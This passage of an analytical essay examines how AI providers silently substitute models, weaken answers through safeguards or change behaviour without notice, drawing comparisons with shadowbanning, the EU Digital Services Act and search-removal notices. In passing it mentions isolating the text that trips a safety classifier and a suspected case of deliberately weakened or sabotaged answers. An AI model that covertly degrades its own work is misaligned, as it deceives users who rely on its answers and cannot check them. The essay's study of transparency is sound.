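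If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, but a small drop in the reliability of each call could explain it. If a job needs ten independent calls to succeed, lowering each call's success rate from 99% to 96% reduces the share of jobs that finish from $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ to $0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$. A shallow diagnosis in the second call may also look fine until the tests fail in the eighth, so the engineer is likely to start looking in the wrong place.

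### What the engineer can rule out

If the log shows refusals, the engineer soon finds that the third call in each failed job came back with the category "cyber", which explains why the jobs stopped. She still has to find the text that set off the classifier, which she can do by removing parts of the request until it passes. Perhaps a colleague added deliberately damaged test images on Wednesday, in which case she can leave those files out or set up a fallback.

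If the log shows that Opus 4.8 answered the third call, a bad fix means either that Opus 4.8 made a mistake Fable 5 would have avoided or that the job was too hard for both. The developer can rerun the failed jobs on Opus 4.8 alone to see whether they fail at the same point, then compare them with similar jobs that Fable 5 finished by itself. This won't settle every case, but she knows which calls to examine.

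If every call shows a normal answer from Fable 5, she has to begin with her own company's work. She restores last week's version of the agent and its tools, and the failures continue. She reruns Monday's jobs in case Thursday's were harder, and now those fail too. The cause probably lies with the provider, but at least six explanations remain:

- The model name was a moving label, and the provider attached it to a new version.
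- The provider introduced a bug or changed a setting.
- The provider switched to a cheaper model to save money.
- A safeguard rewrote some of the prompts.
- A safeguard substituted another model.
- A safeguard weakened the answers.

Requesting a fixed snapshot rules out only the first explanation. The other five can leave identical log entries. A statistical audit might confirm that the answers had changed, but it wouldn't show why, and the engineer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. She could wait for the provider to fix a bug, but if a safeguard is working as intended, she would need to appeal or move the work elsewhere.

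### Tests and retries

Developers usually guard against such problems with regression tests, which rerun stored cases after every change to check that what worked before still works. A failure can be traced to that change only if nothing else has changed. If an engineer edits an agent's instructions on Wednesday and the provider changes the model's behavior overnight, Thursday's failures will seem to come from her edit, and she may undo it even though it was good.

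Saved test cases tend to be tidier than real ones. A test project with three short files may never trigger a safeguard that a customer's project triggers every day. If the provider reports a refusal, a developer can add the blocked request to her tests, but if it hides the intervention, she doesn't know which request to add.

Retries are another standard protection. If a call fails at random 10% of the time, three independent attempts all fail only 0.1% of the time. But a classifier that flagged a request once will often flag the same text again. If a program detects a refusal, it can stop retrying and switch to another model. If the answer has been silently weakened, the program detects only that the tests failed, so it resends the request. The developer pays again and may get another weakened answer. Retrying could even lead to more checks. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI's checks could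 extend to all of a person's requests after several looked risky.

### How Anthropic found three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's engineers had similar trouble explaining the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. Finding the causes took them weeks, even with access to the company's code, settings and test systems. The table gives the dates and causes from Anthropic's postmortem.

| Change | In force | Intended benefit | Effect |
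|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, because the app sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | Worse code |

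The first change was the easiest to identify because Anthropic had announced it inside the product. The company then made the effort setting more prominent, but most users kept the lower default. Anthropic restored the higher default after customers said they would rather reduce the effort themselves for simple tasks. Announcing a change doesn't guarantee that users will act on it, but it does let them object to something specific.

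The bug was harder to diagnose. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session whose cache had expired, so that the system would have less text to process again. But the deletions continued, so Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Each deletion also prevented the system from reusing its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected, a complaint that had seemed unrelated.

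Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests had missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave its Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 models the faulty code changes to review, along with the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

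The word limits had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic had instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more, at most 100 in its final answer. It noticed the damage only during the investigation, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates only the first two did. When Fortune reported on the complaints on April 14, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), none of the three was in force in the latest version of Claude Code. Some people may still have been using an older version, and complaints take time to become news. A developer who looked for the cause among that week's changes would have missed it.

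Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It also promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Anthropic wanted to find the problem. Its customers could supply examples, but they could not turn off an internal experiment or test the system prompt line by line.

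### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

Providers are much more open about replacing whole models. A developer can usually choose between a snapshot and an *alias*, a name the provider can attach to a newer version. OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is a snapshot, while `chat-latest` is an alias for the newest model in paid versions of ChatGPT. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI reports moving this alias on November 24, 2026, and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for production instead.

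A snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it. The table shows the minimum notice that each company's documentation gave in early December 2026.

| Service | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Claude API | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with a 404 error |
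| Gemini API | Two weeks for previews; the model guide gives no figure for stable models | Some fail, and Google sends others to a newer model |

Anthropic often gives developers only the minimum 60 days' notice before retiring a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced on November 23, 2026 that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. It emails customers who use the model and lets them export a record of their usage so they can find forgotten programs that still depend on it. Its newer model names, such as `claude-fable-5`, contain no date, so developers can't tell from the name whether it refers to a fixed version.

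On June 11, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11, which matches its six-month notice policy. But on October 14, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, only three months later, though both appear to be generally available models. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the shutdown schedule doesn't indicate whether either reason applied here.

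OpenAI also advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching. The chance to make this comparison is the main benefit of a notice period. While both models are available, the engineer with the failing agent could run the same 50 jobs on each and attribute any difference to the model with some confidence. Once the old model is gone, she can only compare the new model's answers with her records of the old one's.

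Web standards offer a way to send such warnings directly to software. Erik Wilde's *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (RFC 8594, 2019) defines a line that a server can add to a response to give the date when a web address will probably stop working. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (RFC 9745, 2025), by Sanjay Dalal and Wilde, adds one for the date from which developers should stop relying on it. For Opus 4.5, the two lines might read:

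`Deprecation: @1795392000`

`Sunset: Fri, 22 Jan 2027 00:00:00 GMT`

The long number represents November 23, 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. Monitoring software could read these lines and alert an engineer who had missed the email. The standards don't fit language models perfectly because they attach a date to a web address, which many models can share, so a developer might think the whole service was closing. OpenAI avoids this by giving individual models a `shutdown_date` that software can look up.

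### The dated name that Google redirected

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers had been requesting the previous one as `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, and many took the date in the name to mean that the model would not change. At the end of the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version" and that developers didn't need to do anything. Willison (2025) had rushed out an update to his software to support the new model's name before he read that far.

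The redirect from the March model to the May model was public, and it was also visible in API responses. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer posted a response with the May model in its `modelVersion` field. The customer had requested the March model and expected an error if that name was no longer valid. They had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code.

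Other developers in the same thread reported failing internal tests, slower answers and prompts they had to rewrite. One developer's tool for comparing legal texts no longer worked well. These complaints came from people who were already angry, so they can't show how common the problem was. A public test of how well models recalled long stories gave better evidence. After the redirect, the March and May model names scored almost the same, while a separate experimental name, which users believed still led to the original March model, scored much higher.

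Google had promoted the new version as better at coding, and it ranked first on a leaderboard for building web apps. But a model can get better at building web pages while getting worse at handling long documents, so Google could not know that every customer would welcome the change. A developer of a legal tool needed to test the new version on their own work, and the redirect left no time for that.

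Google then paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand, which removed the experimental name as well. Forum users turned to Vertex AI, the version of the service for Google's cloud customers. They set the model's randomness to zero, fixed its random seed, and compared its answers and word probabilities under each name. The March and May names gave different results, so the users concluded that Vertex AI still served the original. Their test seems sound, and it gave developers who had lost the original model a workaround, but users had to discover it themselves.

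Some of the harm involved safety settings. Techzine reports that a developer named Darcy asked Google to restore consent-based settings that had allowed his app to handle sensitive material. The app served trauma survivors, according to the forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*. A reply to the post blamed the redirect but conceded that Google's policy for previews technically allowed it. Google acknowledged Darcy's report but did not immediately explain what had happened. If the reply was right, a general model update also changed which requests the model would answer, and a developer checking only for worse writing or code would have missed the change.

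A Google product manager responded to the wider complaints in the thread *Massive Regression* by promising to "give developers early notice if we are switching anything" and to publish guidelines on the stability of model names. Google later redirected the May name too. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed this to a customer who had noticed worse answers.

Google now says in its model guide that stable models "usually don't change" and that it gives two weeks' notice by email before a breaking change to an alias ending in `latest`. But Google still redirects model names, including stable ones, to other models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until December 31. On October 8, Google announced in its release notes that the model was deprecated and that requests for it were already going to Gemini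 3.8 Flash.

More recent redirects came with some warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google gave 29 days' notice before it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1. The replacement uses different settings, so some programs need code changes. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, after two weeks' notice. The price per token is the same, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens on complex tasks and take longer.

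Redirecting requests to a replacement model, rather than letting them fail, keeps a small shop's chatbot working even if nobody has looked at its code for a year. An error is safer for a company that has tested one model carefully, because it prevents an untested model from replacing it. Google Cloud takes the second approach on Vertex AI, where its documentation says a stable model becomes inaccessible after its retirement date. Google could serve both kinds of developer by letting them choose whether to accept a replacement, as Anthropic does for safety fallbacks in its API.

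### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Developers had argued about unannounced changes since the early days of GPT-4. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less intelligent.

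In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changed behavior rather than lost capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that neither version was really working out the answer. The March version nearly always guessed "prime," and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime." In the coding test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code easier to read in a chat window but stopped it from running when the study's researchers submitted the whole answer. The researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

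In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to the test and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March version was only guessing. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which is itself a change in behavior. The criticism therefore discredits the most dramatic figure and the claim about programming, but it doesn't rule out some decline.

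The difference between a formatting change and a loss of skill matters to an engineer mostly when she chooses a repair. Formatting marks can break her agent as completely as a loss of skill, but she can remove them with one line of code. If the model has lost the skill, she needs another model. In 2023, developers could at least compare two named snapshots to find out which had happened. A developer who suspects a hidden safeguard has no second named version to request for comparison.

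### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers need the models they study to remain available so that others can check their results. The experiments on prompt rewriting by Jahani and colleagues, for example, used DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has since shut down. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for continuing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make old models public again eventually, but outsiders cannot use them until then.

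When OpenAI retires a model, developers also lose the fine-tuned versions they built on it. From January 6, 2027, even existing fine-tuning customers won't be able to create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-service system.

Developers are also losing some of the controls that make experiments easier to repeat. Anthropic's newest API version rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. The forum users who compared Gemini's answers under two names relied on setting it to zero. A researcher who can't set the temperature has to collect more answers to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

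A redirect can lead researchers to attribute results to the wrong model. For example, a researcher who requested the March 2025 Gemini preview on May 10 and recorded only the name in the request would publish another model's results under that name. The researcher can correct this if they kept the full response, because its `modelVersion` field shows which model answered. A hidden safeguard may leave no record that would allow a correction. Someone who tested Fable 5 on frontier AI development in its first two days can't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on the system as it was then, even though the model is still available.

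### Who pays for a wrong answer?

Customers usually complain to the company whose product they used, whichever model it runs on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after the chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved no hidden intervention, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the ruling shows that blaming its software may do little to help a company.

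Suppose the coding agent gives a customer a bad fix that deletes some of their files. If the provider had refused the request, the agent would have had no fix to deliver. If the log had shown that a weaker model answered, the company could have held the fix back for closer review, and a customer might fairly ask why it didn't. When the provider silently weakens the answer, the company misses that chance and may still have to compensate the customer. It would also struggle to recover the money from the provider, because its own records show an ordinary answer from the model it requested and contracts with software providers often limit such claims.

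### What a notice period can't cover

A model's retirement affects all its users on a date known in advance, whereas a safety intervention depends on what a request contains. The agent might run for months without triggering one, until a customer uploads a strange file. No provider could warn the company 60 days before that happens, and the engineer can't prepare by testing a replacement, because she doesn't know which requests will need it.

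Providers also have reasons to act quickly and to withhold some details. If someone finds a way to make a model help with an attack, it would be reckless to leave the weakness open for six months so that developers can adapt. Publishing exact details of a new classifier might help attackers get around it.

Those reasons don't prevent a provider from announcing the date of a classifier change in the changelog that lists new models and retirements. With that date, the engineer would know that something had changed between Monday and Thursday. She would still need a notice in each response to learn which of Thursday's jobs the change had affected.

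## What do shadowbanning and search removals show about hidden suppression?

Social media platforms and search engines suppressed material, with and without notice, long before chatbots became popular, so there is more evidence about the results. *Shadowbanning* means reducing a user's visibility without telling them. Inforrm (2022) traces the original meaning to 2001. In its classic form, a forum hides a troublemaker's posts from everyone else. A spammer or troll who learns of a ban can open a new account in minutes, but one who still sees their own posts may keep posting for a week before realizing that nobody else can see them.

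According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, Meta obtained a patent in 2015 for a system that would keep showing a blocked comment to the person who wrote it so that they didn't realize it was blocked. Meta told the essay's author that its patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses.

Platforms now more often use an algorithm to show a post to fewer people. Inforrm notes that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally denied shadowbanning, relying on the word's 2001 meaning, although most platforms would admit to reducing the visibility of some content. The platforms' denials and users' complaints could therefore both be true if the two sides meant different things by the word.

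### An audit of Twitter

In 2018, Twitter acknowledged that some accounts had been hard to find but attributed this to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested that explanation on more than 2.5 million profiles.

Their software checked whether Twitter left an account out of its suggestions, left it out of search results even when someone typed the exact name, or replaced its tweets with a message that they were unavailable. The researchers started with four groups of accounts and followed replies and retweets to other users. The table shows what they found in April 2020.

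| Starting accounts | Profiles tested | Restricted profiles | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen users | 424,489 | 9,967 | 2.34% |
| Accounts listed as bots | 1,179,949 | 23,358 | 1.97% |
| Famous users | 908,131 | 6,805 | 0.74% |
| Members of the French parliament | 348,640 | 1,746 | 0.50% |

Le Merrer and colleagues found that restricted accounts were clustered, whereas a bug striking users at random would have spread them fairly evenly. Among the 703 accounts around one randomly chosen user, about 319 were restricted, compared with the roughly 16 expected from a random bug. The probability of such a result under the random model is around $10^{-315}$. Users with a restricted neighbor were nearly four times as likely as others to be restricted themselves.

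This is strong evidence against a random bug, but a faulty rule could produce the same pattern. It might wrongly restrict everyone who discusses a certain subject, and those people would tend to know one another. The audit therefore doesn't show whether Twitter meant to restrict these users. The researchers also probably missed some restrictions, because they had no test for tweets that Twitter only ranked lower.

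Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, audited about 25,000 American Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadowbans were relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified accounts were less likely. That pattern fits a deliberate system aimed at spam, although such a system could still make many mistakes.

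### What users believed and what platforms told them

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, surveyed social media users. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2% believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook users and 4.1% for Twitter users.

The survey measured belief, so it can't show how many people were right. People may blame a shadowban when their posts are unpopular, or be shadowbanned without suspecting it. The Twitter figure is higher than any rate in the 2020 audit, but this doesn't prove that users exaggerated. If a platform restricted a different 2% of its accounts each month, an audit on any one day would find 2% restricted, but the platform would have restricted 24% by the end of the year.

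Users who suspected a shadowban could seldom get a clear answer. According to Inforrm, platforms' usual explanations included technical glitches, chance, and posts that weren't engaging enough. Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls this problem "black box gaslighting". People assume that a company understands its own algorithm, and the company can use that assumption to make them doubt what they have observed. *Platform gaslighting* (2025) extends the argument to users who received dismissive replies from both automated systems and staff.

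The term "gaslighting" fits best when users were right that they were being suppressed. A truthful denial of shadowbanning may sound exactly like a lie, so outsiders need a test like the Twitter audit to tell the difference. Outsiders also can't judge from tone alone whether Anthropic was truthful when it denied in November 2026 that it had trained Claude to sabotage people's work.

Samuel Mayworm, who studied marginalized users at the University of Michigan, advised platforms to explain why they suppress certain kinds of content and to stop denying that they do so (University of Michigan, *Shadowbanning*). CDT recommended that companies publish all the circumstances in which they moderate content without telling the user (Thakur, *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*). Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 came close to providing this kind of policy-level disclosure. CDT also wanted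 companies to give outside researchers enough data to check such statements, but the system card did not provide such data.

### Do people behave better when they get an explanation?

Shadowbanning treats the user as an adversary who would only use an explanation to get around the rules. But many people whose posts moderators remove didn't know the rule.

Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied post removals on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of discussion groups. Their abstract, quoted in the forum post *Transparency in moderation really matters*, describes a sample of 32 million posts. They sorted moderators' explanations for removals and compared them with what users did next. Users in groups that explained removals were less likely to have later posts removed.

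The researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so moderators who explain their decisions may also run friendlier groups or have better-behaved members. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This result points the same way but has the same weakness, because people may get more explanations in groups they already like.

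Explaining why a post was removed may help people who weren't moderated themselves. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed 5.9 million users of two large Reddit groups over 13 months. Users who saw explanations under other people's removed posts later posted more than similar users who hadn't seen any.

Reddit's results apply only partly to chatbots. After a notice, a person whose question was wrongly flagged can leave out a suspicious file or describe their purpose more clearly. But chatbot conversations are usually private, so few other people can see a refusal and learn from it. Published examples of flagged and permitted requests could partly make up for this.

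### The duty to give reasons

In the European Union, a platform that shadowbans someone may be breaking the law. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service that restricts a user's content because it considers it illegal or contrary to its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty covers removing or demoting content, cutting off payments, and suspending an account or part of the service.

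The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the service relied on, and the ways to challenge the decision. The service must also disclose any use of automated tools to make the decision. A platform that complies therefore gives notice of each restriction and the reason for it, which is far more than CDT had asked for.

Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content. A platform can still shadowban a network of accounts that advertises fake pills, but it can't secretly hide the posts of someone who repeatedly insults strangers. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) complains that the law has "effectively outlawed" the tool that platforms relied on against trolls, despite warnings from experts.

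Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, accepts that explanations can help spammers and criminals evade moderation but, in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), considers this worry mostly theoretical because platforms comply so poorly that users still get too little information. The law also makes an exception for bulk spam, so platforms can still use shadowbanning where the case for it is strongest. Moderators do lose a useful tool against persistent trolls, because the law aims to protect people whom a platform restricts by mistake.

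### Mekić v X

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, criticized an EU proposal to scan private chats for images of child abuse in a post on X, formerly Twitter. An automated system at X associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

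X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out two days after the post, when other users mentioned that they couldn't find his account. He wrote to X and got an automatic reply that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction. X had since decided that the post broke no rules and had restored the account.

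In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that none of X's messages to Mekić met the DSA's requirements. X argued that Article 17 applies to specific pieces of information, and that it had restricted an account. The court answered that hiding the account also hid everything in it. X also objected that it was too large to write to every affected user, but the court replied that large platforms have more obligations under the DSA.

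But Mekić's victory under Article 17 was incomplete. The court found a breach in its reasoning but refused to issue a formal declaration, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him and hadn't claimed any harm from the breach. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, incorrectly summarizes the court as having declared a violation.

Mekić, who paid for a premium account, won $1.87 under contract law, the share of his subscription fee he had asked for. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court held that this clause was unfair under EU consumer law, so X had broken its contract by restricting him without justification. The court also ordered X to give him a proper way to contact the company, with a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to do so.

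Mekić had an unusually clear case because anyone could search for his name and see that it was missing. Leerssen warns that users will have more trouble proving that a platform has merely ranked them lower. Silent degradation of a chatbot's answers is even harder to prove.

### How much secrecy did X need?

Mekić also used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to demand the information X held about him. A court ordered X to provide it, including notes from its internal moderation system. X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out, claiming the full text would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its safeguards.

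The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes, considered each part separately, and rejected most of X's claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). For example, X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels on his own account would let him get around the system, and the court did not accept a general risk of evasion as enough.

The court did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could use them to learn how quickly X's systems respond. X could give Mekić the day of each action instead. The usual argument for secrecy is that adversaries learn from whatever a company reveals, and this approach tests that argument separately for each detail. An AI company could use the same approach to decide what to include in a notice. For example, it may be safe to reveal that a classifier flagged a request, even when it isn't safe to reveal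 the exact score.

### Do these duties reach chatbots?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the strictest category under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months ending September 30.

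The designation brings extra duties that will apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being, among other things. But the designation doesn't settle whether OpenAI must tell users when it weakens an answer. That depends on Article 17, which applies to hosting services of any size, and a chatbot probably isn't hosting the answers it writes.

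Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) explain in *Between search and platform* that this is because a hosting service stores information that users provide, whereas the model produces its own answers. They argue that ChatGPT does host users' stored prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up and can share. Article 17 should therefore entitle someone to an explanation if OpenAI removes their custom GPT from its public store for breaking the rules. The same reasoning would not cover rerouting a question to a weaker model, because that doesn't make anything the user provided less visible.

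Article 17 also covers suspending part of a service because of something the user provided. A lawyer could argue that a stored prompt counts as hosted information, so a provider that withholds its best model because of that prompt has suspended part of the service. The Amsterdam court's broad reading of Article 17 gives this argument a little support. But the argument depends on the disputed claim that ChatGPT hosts prompts, and a court would have to read "suspension" very broadly to cover a slightly worse answer. A European developer whose answers Anthropic had secretly weakened in June 2026 would probably have had a poor case.

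OpenAI's reports reflect the narrower reading. Its DSA transparency report for 2024 lists actions such as closing accounts, disabling shared links, blocking search results and removing custom GPTs. The report has no category for refused, rerouted or altered answers. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company "may notify" users when it takes action against them, though it must do so where Article 17 applies.

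The new designation may still reveal some information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI must consider risks from systems related to its search feature, and that the chat function may qualify as one. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study those risks. They might use it to find out how often ChatGPT's safety router switches models and how often it does so by mistake, but the affected users still wouldn't be notified.

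Mekić's other two routes, consumer law and the GDPR, look more promising for an individual because neither depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A consumer in the EU who pays for a particular model could argue that a term allowing the provider to substitute any other model is unfair. They could also use the GDPR to request the safety labels attached to their account. A company that builds software on an API would have more difficulty, since consumer rules usually don't protect businesses and the GDPR protects only people's personal data.

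### Notices in search results

Article 17 protects the person whose material a platform suppresses. Search engines have more experience with notices for the people looking for it.

In 2002, the Church of Scientology used American copyright law to make Google stop listing pages from a site critical of the church. After protests, Google began sending removal requests to a public archive, now called Lumen and long based at Harvard University, and linking to them from its search results. Someone searching for a removed page could then see that Google had removed a result because of a copyright complaint, and follow the link to find out who had complained.

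Lumen lets researchers study removals that no single user could see. They can look for companies that send thousands of mistaken complaints, or people who use false copyright claims to hide bad publicity. But the archive also created a problem for copyright owners. A complaint has to identify the page its sender wants removed, so a full copy can lead readers to a pirated film. Lumen later shortened the web addresses in its public copies and made readers request the complete version.

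Google gave less detail on its Chinese search engine, which it launched in January 2006 and censored to comply with Chinese rules. When it left out results, it added a notice saying it had done so because of local laws, regulations and policies. The notice didn't identify the missing pages or the official who wanted them removed, but readers could see that the results were incomplete and look elsewhere. Google stopped censoring the service in March 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site.

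Even that bare notice was less misleading than the message Ablove and colleagues saw when Qwen censored an answer. The message described a connection problem, so a user might try to fix their own internet connection.

Website operators have a standard way to disclose legal blocks. When a browser requests a page, the server replies with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a page it can't find. In 2016, the Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 7725, a standard by Tim Bray that added the code 451 for "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". A 451 response should explain which law applies and whom it affects. It can also name the company carrying out the block, which may not be the authority that ordered it.

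Software can count 451 responses automatically, just as a developer can count refusals in an API log. But the standard states that the code may not always appear, because an authority may forbid a site from revealing a block. A normal reply therefore doesn't rule out interference, and neither does an ordinary `end_turn` in an AI provider's log.

The code also applies only to legal demands. An AI company that declines a request under its own safety policy needs a different label, so that users don't mistake the company's choice for a government order.

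### When a notice exposes someone

A precise notice about a removal can harm the person the removal is supposed to protect. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain outdated or irrelevant results from searches for their name, which is often called the right to be forgotten. The pages stay online, and readers can still find them with other search terms.

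Suppose a woman gets Google to remove an old article about her bankruptcy from the results for her name. If a search for her name showed a notice that Google had removed one result at her request, an employer would learn that she had something to hide and might go looking for it. A notice that identified the article would defeat the purpose of removing it.

In November 2014, European data protection regulators issued guidance allowing search engines to tell users that results might be incomplete, but only if nobody could conclude from the message that a particular person had requested a removal. To meet this condition, Google shows a notice on searches for most names, whether or not it has removed anything, saying that some results may have been removed under European data protection law. The notice works like a policy-level disclosure shown at the time of the search, and users can't tell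 from it whether a specific page is missing.

Vague information can also lead people to suspect the wrong person. In July 2014, Google told the BBC that it would no longer show a 2007 blog post by the journalist Robert Peston in certain searches. The post was about Stan O'Neal, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, and many people assumed that he had asked for the removal. The request apparently came from someone who had commented on the post.

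Spain's data protection agency later objected to how Google combined the two systems. In May 2022, it fined Google €10 million, in part because the company had passed people's removal requests to Lumen without a legal basis. The requests could include the person's identity, their email address, their reasons and the web address they wanted removed. The agency concluded that adding this information to another publicly accessible database frustrated the purpose of the request. Sharing requests with Lumen had made copyright removals more accountable, but it was harmful when private individuals were trying to protect their own information.

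Most chatbot safety notices don't create this problem. The woman whose question about damaged image files is wrongly flagged already knows what she asked, so a notice reveals nothing about her to anyone else. But a notice about a blocked name can reveal something about the person named. If ChatGPT had explained in 2024 that it was blocking a name because of that person's legal complaint, it would have drawn attention to the complaint. Its unexplained errors, however, set off false rumors about a member of the Rothschild family. A general statement that ChatGPT may omit information about some people for legal or privacy reasons would have given users a plausible explanation without confirming who had complained.

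### A missing post and a bad answer

Some methods for detecting a shadowban would also detect hidden restrictions on a chatbot. If a provider restricts a whole account, as OpenAI's early checks on programmers often did, the user can repeat the requests from another account and compare the answers. If the provider reacts to the content of a request, the second account will get a weakened answer too, so the comparison won't reveal the restriction.

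The main difference is that shadowbanning and search removals usually leave the original content intact. X made Mekić's post hard to find but didn't change its text. He could still read it, his followers could share it, and once X lifted the restriction, new readers saw exactly what he had written. When Google removes a link, the page usually stays online and the other results are still accurate.

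When a provider silently degrades an answer, it usually can't restore a better version because the model never wrote one, and the user may already have acted on the worse answer. If a weakened security review missed a flaw in a program that was then released, switching off the safeguard won't remove the flaw. An explanation three months later, like the one X gave Mekić, would come too late to help much.

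An output filter that cuts off an answer is closer to a search removal, since the user isn't left with something false. Silently substituting another model falls in between. The second model may give a good answer, but if it makes a mistake, the user has the same problem as with a degraded answer.

Other people can also notice a shadowban. Mekić learned about his because people looked for his account and told him it had disappeared. A chatbot's answer often has only one reader, who never sees the answer they would otherwise have received.

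## What happens to trust once people know that interventions can be hidden?

Chatbot users can rarely check an answer for hidden interference, so their trust in it depends largely on what the provider has promised and whether the provider has kept past promises.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

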